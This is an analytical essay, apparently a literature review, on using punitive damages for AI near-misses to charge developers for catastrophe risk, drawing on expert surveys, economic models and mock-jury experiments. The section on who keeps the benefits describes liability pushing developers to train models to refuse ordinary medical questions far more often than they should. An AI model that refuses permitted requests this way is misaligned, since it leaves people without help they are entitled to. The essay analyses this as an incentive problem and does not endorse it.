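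Weil expects each side to bring its own expert. Suppose the developer's expert puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.01% and the plaintiffs' expert puts it at 10%. The implied charges are $100 million and $100 billion. Their ordinary average is about $50 billion, while their geometric mean is $3.2 billion, about 32 times the lower charge and 1/32 of the higher one. A jury that uses the ordinary average gives the plaintiffs' expert nearly all the influence. The award doubles if that expert says 20% instead of 10%, but falls by less than 0.1% if the developer's expert says 0.001% instead of 0.01%.

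### How widely beliefs differ

Surveys suggest that a log standard deviation as large as 2 is realistic. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses 1,321 AI researchers' 2023 estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A lognormal distribution with that median and mean would have a log standard deviation of about 1.5.

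That figure covers only disagreement between people, and each person is also unsure of their own estimate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in forecasts about AI to disagreement between experts and about half to the experts' own uncertainty. If the same were true of catastrophe estimates, the total log standard deviation would be about 2.2, not counting uncertainty about how much harm a catastrophe would do.

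The estimates also depend on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, and by 2100 at 2% and 10%. When the speed of progress was not specified, experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). That paper contrasts these figures with Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic.

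Expert panels can be hard to reconcile. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave one of the 24, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave no more than a one-in-four chance that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031, even though their forecast used a far lower threshold for deaths and covered every way AI might cause them.

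Experts and forecasters agree more about moderate accidents than about the worst ones. For the same 50-death event by 2050, the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with an exceptional record, gave 70%. The general public, from which courts draw jurors, gave 35%. On extinction-level risks, Kauk notes, experts and superforecasters have differed by roughly a factor of ten. An audience can differ from the experts by more than the experts differ among themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard, taken before the talk began.

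Using AI models as neutral experts would probably make a jury more confident without giving it much new evidence. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models and found much closer agreement, with a median answer of 10% and the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, researchers or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have already published.

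These questions concern AI in general, whereas a jury would have to judge one system at the time of its release. Evidence about how that system failed could narrow the range. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) goes further, arguing that liability works well despite disagreement because it grows with the risk that real injuries reveal, so nobody has to settle the dispute in advance. This is true of compensatory damages, but punitive damages for a near-miss depend on harm that did not happen, so a court would have to settle the dispute. In the AXRP interview, Weil accepts that disagreement makes his scheme harder to carry out but says that regulators would have a harder job, because they need to know what to do about the risk as well as how large it is.

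### Who keeps the benefits

The case for charging the mean assumed that developers keep all the benefits of their systems. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because they do not. The most capable AI systems are useful for almost anything, so much of their value goes to people who never pay the developer. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm but keeps only part of the benefits, which discourages some releases that would do more good than harm.

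The developer may also release the system but make it less useful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer to hurt themselves, it has reason to train the model to refuse far more often than it should. The same applies to a medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. Liability could also push developers to sell to businesses instead of the public, because members of the public are more likely to be vulnerable. Under negligence, a developer pays only if its decision to offer the feature was unjustified.

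Weil replies that strict liability, properly applied, discourages only innovation whose risks exceed its expected benefits. That is correct only if the developer receives the benefits. The system in the earlier example earned its developer a profit of $350 million but had an external benefit of $5 billion. Weil recognizes that AI may benefit outsiders and argues that governments should pay for those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes. Letting developers impose risks on other people would be a poorly targeted subsidy.

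In principle, Weil is right. If an average system has an external benefit, the award that leads to the right release decisions is the mean expected harm minus that benefit. With a mean expected harm of $14.8 billion and an external benefit of $5 billion, that award is $9.8 billion. But the award that leads to the right safety spending is still $14.8 billion, because the external benefit does not reduce the value of precautions. No single award leads to both the right release decisions and the right safety spending, but the full $14.8 billion award combined with a $5 billion payment on release does. Ramakrishnan quotes Shavell making the same argument for strict liability in general.

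Actual subsidies fall well short of this. Weil cites the billions of dollars Congress has allocated, and he grants that people can reasonably dispute both the amount and the targeting. Ramakrishnan cites a report that large American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026. A few billion dollars would be under 1% of that and could match the external benefit of only one system like the one in the example. A government would not need to match the whole benefit if it knew which projects were in doubt. The $350 million project, for instance, needs only $50 million to go ahead. But a government that cannot identify such projects has to pay the profitable ones as well.

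Even a generous subsidy may not restore the lost features. A developer paid to release a model still saves money by making it refuse medical questions. Only a payment tied to each useful capability would change that, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will create one or that officials could run it well.

If the right subsidy is missing, a somewhat lower award can be a tolerable substitute. In the safety-spending model, reducing k from 1 to 0.6 is enough to save the $350 million project. The weaker incentive to take care costs society about $15 million, compared with a gain of almost $5 billion. This tradeoff becomes much worse if the project needs a large reduction, or if courts give the same reduction to developers that would have released their systems anyway.

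Weil would reduce developers' liability only if making them pay destroyed more external benefit than it prevented in external harm, and there were no better way to reward the benefit. If developers can make their systems much safer without making them much less useful, liability mainly encourages them to do so. He adds in *The Case for AI Liability* that fears of liability slowing innovation are overstated, because a technology as promising as AI will still attract investment after developers pay for its risks. This argument is persuasive for a profitable commercial product, but less so for a model that a developer gives away. Ramakrishnan credits open releases with enabling independent safety research and limiting the power of a few companies, but those benefits bring the developer little revenue to pay an award.

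In 1880, an English judge wrote that if the profits from a dangerous machine cannot cover the damage it does, the machine harms the public and ought to be suppressed. Ramakrishnan answers that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their supply, even though vaccines are among the most beneficial products.

Most of Ramakrishnan's examples are better objections to strict liability for ordinary harm than to punitive damages for near-misses. A wrong diagnosis or an unwise answer about a medicine is almost no evidence of catastrophe risk, so it should not lead to punitive damages for that risk. Weil's formula would not prevent this, because the total damages under it are the same however weak the link between the injury and a catastrophe. A judge would first have to ask whether the injury had any real connection to a catastrophe.

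The objection is harder to avoid when one capability creates both the risk and the benefit. A model that finds flaws in software can help criminals attack a power grid and help the grid's operators defend it. Ramakrishnan expects such models to become common, after which releasing another one could help defenders more than attackers. A court could allow for this by subtracting the catastrophes a release is likely to prevent from those it is likely to cause. Both numbers would be guesses, and the developer would have a strong incentive to exaggerate how many catastrophes the release would prevent.

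### The case for erring high

A company can recover from an excessive award, or another company can take its place, but nobody can reverse human extinction. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) shows that an irreversible decision has an extra cost if waiting would bring better information, even for someone who is indifferent to risk. Similarly, Weil says in the AXRP interview that a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction should perhaps wait six months for better tools to inspect its system.

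Suppose a system is worth $3 billion to society and has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would do $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so releasing the system now has an expected net benefit of $1 billion. Waiting six months costs $200 million but reveals whether the flaw exists. The expected net benefit of waiting is 0.99 × $3 billion − $200 million, or $2.77 billion, so waiting is far better.

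A developer that receives the full $3 billion of benefit and pays the correct $2 billion charge for the risk compares the same two figures as society, so it waits. If the charge is a tenth of that, releasing now is worth $2.8 billion to the developer, slightly more than waiting, so it goes ahead. The value of waiting is therefore a good reason to avoid charging too little, but it doesn't justify charging more than the expected harm, because the correct charge already gives the developer enough reason to wait.

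Irreversibility justifies a higher award if the estimate of harm leaves something out. The earlier figure of $80 quadrillion for human extinction leaves out future generations, but a court can include them in the estimate. If it then also sets the award higher because extinction is permanent, it counts the same loss twice. Waiting may also help other developers, who can learn from the tests without paying for them, and the correct charge does not reward that benefit.

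The precautionary argument sets no obvious upper limit on the award either. If a dollar too little does a hundred times as much harm as a dollar too much, the quantile rule gives an award of $211 billion in the lognormal example, which very few developers could pay. A larger award also has little effect on a developer that believes its system is harmless, because such a developer expects to pay nothing. Weil concedes that no policy short of a ban can prevent a disaster caused by a system that everyone had good reason to think was safe.

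### The case for erring low

In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the best-known argument for erring on the side of leniency. He thought it was better for courts to permit a business practice that harms competition than to condemn a harmless one. When a court permits a harmful practice, the high profits attract rivals, who eventually bring prices down. But a ruling against a useful practice sets a precedent that leads other companies to give it up too, and its benefits may be lost for many years.

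This argument's point about harsh rulings applies fairly well to AI. If one enormous award persuades every developer to abandon a type of system, nobody will gather the evidence that it was safe. The loss is also hard to see, since people do not sue over a diagnosis that a chatbot never offered. But the size of an award is less permanent than a rule of antitrust law, because another jury can choose a different figure and judges can reduce an excessive one. A precedent that allowed catastrophe charges for the wrong kinds of accident would be a more lasting mistake.

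The argument that markets correct lenient rulings mostly fails for AI catastrophe risk. Monopoly profits attract competitors who undo the harm, but profits from cutting safety attract competitors who cut it too. Users can pressure a developer whose product harms them by leaving, but Weil points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that people who don't use the product have no such influence. A catastrophe might also happen before the market can correct anything.

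If courts set damages too low, governments can correct the mistake faster than markets can. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed in June 2026, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Legislators can also step in when damages are too high. Ramakrishnan cites research crediting a law that shielded vaccine makers from liability with reviving the vaccine market. The case for leaning low is weaker if both mistakes can be corrected, though a legislature cannot restore the victims of a catastrophe the way it can restore a damaged market.

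Negligence law has its own ways to limit errors that are too harsh on defendants. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges dismiss more of the doubtful claims before they reach a jury. This protects useful systems without reducing damages in the strongest cases, whereas a general lean toward low awards would reduce those too.

#### Lives lost to delay

Excessive caution can also kill people by slowing AI progress. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The additional 1.15 million deaths would be as irreversible for the people who die as deaths in a catastrophe.

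In the institute's median expert forecasts, rapid progress raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 10%. A catastrophe that killed 10% of eight billion people would cause 800 million deaths, so the extra 8 percentage points amount to 64 million expected deaths. As a rough comparison, faster progress would save about 58 million lives if the difference in deaths from the three diseases stayed at 1.15 million a year from 2050 to 2100.

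The two totals are close, but both are incomplete. The benefit total leaves out every other disease and all the years before 2050, and the harm total uses 10% of humanity, the smallest loss that would count as a catastrophe. Extinction would kill ten times as many people and prevent all later generations from existing. The medians also come from separate questions, so subtracting one from another gives only a rough idea of what the experts believe.

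Liability would usually delay particular systems rather than slow progress worldwide, and some systems offer far more benefit per unit of risk than others. Delaying a narrow tool for finding malaria drugs could lead to many deaths and prevent almost no catastrophic risk, while delaying an autonomous system that its developer cannot reliably control might lead to few deaths and prevent a lot of that risk. Leaning toward high or low awards for every system would treat these two alike, so the argument from delay is mainly a reason to estimate each system's risk separately.

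## Theory: economic models that weigh AI's benefits against catastrophe

Economists have built formal models that weigh AI's benefits against the risk of disaster. Most of them treat AI as a single technology that society can adopt faster or slower, so a jury can't use them to work out what one developer should pay. But they help show when a charge that is too high does more damage than one that is too low.

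### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should run a technology that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of human extinction for each year of use. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT) and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Society should continue until

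v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI adds g to consumption but carries a chance δ of losing lives worth v(c). The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000, so v is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them.

Jones sets g at 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and δ at 1%, an invented figure. Society should then run AI until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and society should run AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and brings a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a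 half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

If δ is 2%, society should never start, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. A twofold error in the estimated risk can therefore make the difference between running AI for 40 years and never starting. When γ is 1 and the true risk is 1%, awards high enough to make developers act as if it were 2% stop them from ever starting, and expected well-being is 10% lower than it could have been. If the true risk is 2% and low awards make developers act as if it were 1%, they run AI for 40 years and expected well-being is 25% lower. When γ is 2, the losses are 1.4% from the high award and 3.1% from the low one. With either value of γ, the loss from the low award is more than twice the loss from the high one.

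Another version of the model has a single, immediate risk of extinction. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity. AI may also cut the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Singularity | Singularity and half the death rate |
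|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

An excessive award also does much more harm if AI lengthens lives. Suppose developers receive all the benefits of AI and pay k times the expected harm. They will then accept a risk no higher than the figure in the table divided by k. With γ at 2 and k at 10, they reject any risk above 0.49% if AI only raises growth, and any risk above 2.9% if it also halves the death rate. They would therefore reject an AI with a 3% risk in both cases, although society should accept it. Society would lose about 2% of the value of the AI future without the health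 benefits and 26% with them. With k at 0.1, developers would accept a risk of up to 49% without the health benefits and any risk with them.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the singularity case with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because future generations would live longer too. Jones notes that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse in the model would lower all these figures.

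### Spending to make AI safer

These calculations take the risk as fixed. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much of its income society should spend on making it safer. The best share of income, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 years of consumption. Jones starts with a 1% risk over the next decade and assumes that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today.

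Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. Spending nothing is best when

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In Jones's main example the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the original risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3, and safety spending would not be worthwhile.

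If developers made this decision and bore k times the harm, they would multiply the product by k. In the main example, they would stop spending on safety once k fell below about a third. In the earlier safety-spending model the threshold was 0.05, because safety was much cheaper there. Excessive awards can be just as wasteful in this model. If the true risk is 0.1% and k is 10, developers behave as if the risk were 1% and spend 15.8% of GDP on safety work that isn't worth its cost.

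### Waiting to learn

Both of Jones's models require someone to know the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, let society learn about it over time. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has adopted it by then may be unable to switch back. In the main example, a sector should adopt once

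QN − QO > μλη × [QO/(ρ − gO) + (d − 1) × QN/(ρ − gN)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| QN, QO | Yearly output with the new and the old technology | Equal at the start |
| μ | Chance that a disaster is coming | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly chance that it arrives, if it is coming | 5% |
| η | Chance that the sector cannot switch back | 50% |
| d | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of QN | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
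| ρ | Discount rate | 4% |
| gO | Growth rate of the old technology | 2% |
| gN | Growth rate of the new technology | 2.6% or 3.8% |

The left side is the sector's gain this year from adopting, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and after 20 such years μ has fallen from 20% to about 8%. Waiting therefore provides information that a sector can still act on if it has not adopted. The best plan starts with the least dangerous sectors and takes about 40 years to reach every sector.

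Faster progress lengthens this to almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth increases the harm from being unable to stop using it. The safest sectors should adopt the technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones should wait longer.

The cost of setting the charge wrong can be calculated from the same numbers. Take the most dangerous sector, with d at 5 and the slower growth rate, and suppose its firms bear no harm except through liability. If they pay for all of the harm, they adopt after 43 years, which is the right time. If k is 0.5, they adopt after 32 years, at a cost in present value of about half a year of the sector's initial output. If k is 2, they adopt after 54 years, at a cost of about a third of a year of output. If k is 10, they wait 81 years, at a cost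 of about two and a half years of output. With no liability they adopt almost immediately, which costs more than 20 years of output.

The correct charge also changes over time. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best tax on a sector is proportional to μ × QN, the chance of disaster multiplied by the power of the technology. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls by more than half while QN grows by about two-thirds. The tax should then be about 30% lower, so a court that copied an old award would set damages too high.

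A single tax rate for every sector usually fails, because firms may have little to lose in the sectors where a new technology is most dangerous to society. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which may damage democracy while earning money for social media platforms. They suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. Punitive damages could in principle also vary by sector, since a jury considers one system at a time.

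Several changes to the assumptions would weaken the case for delay:

- If sectors can always switch back, η is zero and each should adopt as soon as the new technology is more productive.
- If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favors faster adoption, although a gradual start is still best.
- If regulators can prevent misuse directly, waiting for news about it matters less.
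- If people learn about the dangers mainly by using the technology, waiting teaches them little.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume instead that news about the danger arrives at the same rate regardless of how many sectors adopt the technology. That assumption fits Weil's proposal poorly, because near-misses come only from systems in use.

### Testing on a few users first

A developer can release an AI system to a small group first and learn from its use without exposing everyone to its risks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this choice over two periods. In the first, the developer releases the system either to everyone or to a smaller group as a beta test. In the second, it uses what it learned to decide whether to sell the system widely or withdraw it. The harm to outsiders rises with the number of users.

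A developer that ignores the harm its systems could do to other people will release systems that society would test first and keep selling some that society would withdraw. If it has to pay for all the harm its systems actually do to others, and it agrees with the rest of society about the risks, it will make the right choices about testing and release.

Liability fails when the developer is too optimistic. A developer that thinks the harm is a quarter of its true size expects to pay only a quarter of the correct amount, even if courts make no mistakes. Courts could multiply damages by four, but they don't know how optimistic each developer is, and the same multiplier would overcharge a developer with realistic beliefs. A tax set before release could correct for optimism if the government knew what developers believed, but developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, because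 pessimists would pay a lower tax.

Optimism also distorts the size of the test. In the model, the best number of testers depends on Λ, the expected value of what a test would reveal divided by the cost of exposing people to the system:

Number of testers ∝ Λ^(1/(1 − a))

The exponent depends on a, which describes how quickly larger tests become more informative. If a is 0.5, a developer whose estimate of Λ is twice society's will expose four times as many people.

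Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a regulator should limit the size of the first test and then use the results to decide whether to allow a full release. They compare this to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, although Anthropic chose that restriction itself. The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe for the rule to work. The rule also works when developers can't pay for large disasters, unlike liability for actual harm.

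Punitive damages for near-misses would solve part of this problem. The court would set the award using its own estimate of the catastrophe risk, so a developer that believes catastrophe is impossible would still face damages for a near-miss. But the developer would still rely on its own estimate of how likely a near-miss is. If the true chance is one in ten and the developer thinks it is one in a hundred, it expects to pay a tenth of the correct amount.

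A weakness of the argument for regulatory approval is that Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so the regulator is never mistaken in their analysis. In practice, an overly pessimistic regulator could block every developer at once. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment.

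The model also treats irreversible releases narrowly. It represents them by giving the second period no weight, which removes any reason to test. The regulator then permits a system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and bans it otherwise. But a small test that developers can end may still reveal whether a wide release, which they can't undo, would be safe. In that case, the argument for learning first is as strong as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

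### Giving defenders a head start

Who gets access first matters most for AI that helps both attackers and defenders. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker that both use AI to look for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Giving the bank exclusive access to the AI for a period lets it make repairs before the attacker can start searching, and liability for the harm from a break-in gives the bank a reason to use that time well.

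Full liability can still be too much, because when the bank works harder on repairs, the attacker expects the flaws to disappear soon and searches faster. Suppose that moving from half to full liability makes the bank spend another $10 million on defense, which would prevent $15 million of expected harm if the attacker did not react. If the attacker's faster search reduces that benefit to $8 million, society is $2 million worse off, and partial liability is better.

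Because the attacker cannot speed up until it has access to the model, a longer head start lets the bank respond to strong incentives without provoking a faster attack. In Gans's main case, full liability is best if the head start is long enough. This analysis applies to a bank that starts with little exposure. A longer head start also makes everyone else wait longer for the model, so if wide access is valuable enough, the best policy may combine a shorter head start with weaker liability.

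Gans's result applies to AI developers only if someone reacts to their precautions by acting sooner. For instance, hackers might rush to exploit a model before its developer tightens the safeguards. Setting punitive damages too high could then draw developers and hackers into a costly contest. This would not happen if the risk were a system escaping human control by accident, because there would be no attacker to react to the precautions.

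Developers also influence how long the head start lasts. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an AI lab that decides when attackers and defenders each get access to its model. Simultaneous release can leave defenders working harder just to keep up, while early access gives them a protective lead. The lab weighs that lead against what it loses by delaying the general release. Liability for attacks would give the lab a reason to wait longer.

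### Racing a rival

Developers may also hurry because of each other. In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans can. The winner takes the whole prize, V, after an investment of I. The system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each player suffers a loss of D, whichever of them deployed it. Their expected payoffs are

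Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it does not affect the choice. A player prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

Suppose I is $100 billion, π is 90% and D is $10 trillion. If AGI is worth $1 trillion, the leader expects to lose $200 billion and the follower $1 trillion, so each player would rather lead. They will race if AGI is worth more than $111 billion, although deploying it benefits the two of them together only if it is worth more than $2.33 trillion.

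Tan shows that liability can close this gap if the leader alone has to pay at least 2D for an unsafe system, or $20 trillion in the example. Tan calls this the double liability rule, but 2D is the total harm to both players, so k is 1. The leader's own loss does not restrain it, because it would suffer the same loss if the rival deployed. It therefore has to pay for its own loss as well as its rival's.

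Smaller liabilities help in proportion to their size. A $1 trillion liability, a twentieth of the full amount, raises the smallest prize worth racing for from $111 billion to $222 billion, which closes a twentieth of the gap. In the earlier model of safety spending, by contrast, a tenth of the correct liability prevents most of the harm.

No court could collect $20 trillion after a global catastrophe. Tan would therefore require developers to hand over collateral before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that no company or government could post collateral of 2D for a global disaster, and recommends the rule mainly for disasters that civilization would survive. A leading developer might also willingly forfeit the collateral to gain lasting dominance over its rivals.

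The collateral could be smaller than Tan's threshold, which assumes that the leader pays only if its system is unsafe (a 10% chance in the example). Under the proposed rule, a developer that deploys without a certificate forfeits the collateral even if nothing goes wrong. Because that payment is certain, it needs to equal only the expected harm, 2(1 − π)D, or $2 trillion, which is still far more than any insurance policy covers.

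Tan also predicts that a small disaster would not slow the race by persuading people that D is larger, since D does not affect the decision to lead. The disaster could even speed up the race if players think their own systems are safer than their rivals'. A player that thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 85% sees $500 billion of expected benefit in deploying first, and will do so even if the prize is worth nothing. By contrast, only the developer that caused the accident pays a near-miss award, which gives that developer a private reason for caution, provided that it expects such awards and can pay them.

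Liability lowers the catastrophe risk only if both players face it. If a court can hold only one of them liable, the other still deploys for any prize above $111 billion, so the risk is unchanged and the award only determines who wins. This is an extreme version of the concern that strict liability will push AI development abroad.

Sharing the prize would also slow the race. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 48% of it would have the same effect as full liability. Tan suggests making the share larger than the formula requires, because the losses from excessive delay are finite and recoverable, while those from a catastrophe might be neither.

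The model probably understates how much the fear of catastrophe restrains developers. It compares leading with following, assuming that someone will certainly deploy now and that both systems are equally safe. But a developer whose rival is a year behind can spend that year on safety. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring of rivals would let developers wait in this way, at least until one of the rivals gets close to deployment.

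### What the models agree on

In the models of Acemoglu and Lensman, Guerreiro and colleagues, and Tan, developers or firms that ignore the harm to others move too soon, and making them pay for that harm helps. Charging them for the full harm leads them to the right decision if they understand the risk and can pay. Gans's model is the exception, because the attacker responds to stronger defenses by acting sooner.

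Jones disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about what faster progress implies. In Jones's model, faster growth justifies accepting more risk, because the chance of extinction does not depend on how fast AI improves. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the damage grows with the technology, so faster growth is a reason to wait longer before adopting it in the most dangerous sectors. A court that charges developers more for more capable systems implicitly adopts their assumption. That makes sense if the extra capability could help attackers cause more damage, but less so if it makes the system easier to control.

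Waiting is valuable in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and almost worthless in Tan's because only Tan's has a rival who would deploy in the meantime. The earlier example of a developer that waits six months to find out whether its system has a hidden flaw assumes there is no such rival. If a competitor would release an equally dangerous system during those six months, the delay prevents much less harm, and a high award against one developer achieves less.

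Tan's argument for leaning toward caution also conflicts with Jones's results on health, because deaths from delayed treatments cannot be reversed. If AI would greatly lengthen lives and the risk of catastrophe is a few percent, an excessive award could do enormous harm. If the main benefit is higher consumption for people who are already rich, delay does much less harm, and an award that is too low is the greater concern.

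## Experiments: how jurors and judges set punitive awards

In practice, a jury would largely determine k, which the economic models treat as a number that courts set. The jury would decide how badly a developer behaved and name a sum of money. Most of the evidence on how people do this comes from mock trials. The largest series, reported in *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide* (Sunstein, Hastie, Payne and colleagues, 2002), involved more than 8,000 people eligible for jury service and more than 600 mock juries.

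Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, points out that Exxon paid for much of this research and cited it in court while appealing a $5.3 billion award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The researchers state that their conclusions are their own. None of the mock defendants was an AI developer, so any lesson for AI has to be inferred from cases about faulty medicines, cars and trains.

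### Agreement about blame, disagreement about dollars

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each person read ten cases in which a company had injured a customer and owed $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's conduct was on a scale from 0 to 6, another rated how much punishment the company deserved on the same scale, and a third named a sum in punitive damages. The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random and taking their median.

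Two independent sets of these juries agreed closely about outrage (a correlation of 0.87) and punishment (0.89), but much less about the dollar awards (0.42). Men and women, rich and poor, and people of different ethnic groups ranked the cases in almost the same order. Yet in the case where people most wanted to punish the defendant, the juries' awards typically ranged from $500,000 to $15 million.

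Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, attribute this scatter in awards to the dollar scale, which has no upper limit. The same thing happens when people rate the loudness of sounds without a reference point. One person may rate a sound 10 and another 200. If the first person rates the next sound 25, the second will probably rate it 500, because they agree that it is two and a half times as loud.

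People also gave larger awards when the plaintiff's injury was worse, even if the company behaved the same way. In the most heavily punished case, the median award against a large company was $2 million for the more serious injury and $1 million for the less serious one. This tendency would lower awards for AI near-misses, because the injury is small and the reason for a large award is a catastrophe that did not happen.

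Discussion among jurors does not remove the variation in awards. *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, reports an experiment in which 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, watched a video of one of 15 injury cases, wrote down their own verdicts and then deliberated in juries of six. In the five cases with the highest awards, the median award averaged $750,000 before discussion and $3.7 million after it. In the five cases with the lowest awards, the median award barely changed and the juries' punishment ratings fell. Discussion moved people further in the direction they already leaned. A jury that saw an AI near-miss as a lucky escape would probably become harsher as it talked, while a jury that saw it as a minor software fault would probably become more lenient.

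Juries that gave the same punishment rating still awarded very different amounts. Among the 74 juries that chose 6 on a scale from 0 to 8, the median award was $2.75 million and the mean was $9.8 million. A few very large awards would therefore account for most of what developers expect to pay. The middle 80% of these awards ran from $500,000 to $25 million, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 in the natural log of the award. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe vary about as widely, so converting a punishment rating into dollars could add as much uncertainty as the researchers' disagreement does.

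Sunstein and colleagues suggest letting jurors rate how much punishment a company deserves and having the court convert the rating into dollars with a fixed table. In their data, punishment ratings predicted the public's median award slightly better than the juries' own dollar figures. Such a table would make awards more predictable but no closer to the harm a developer risked, because it would be based on the public's idea of a fitting punishment rather than an estimate of catastrophe risk.

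### Do jurors use the multiplier?

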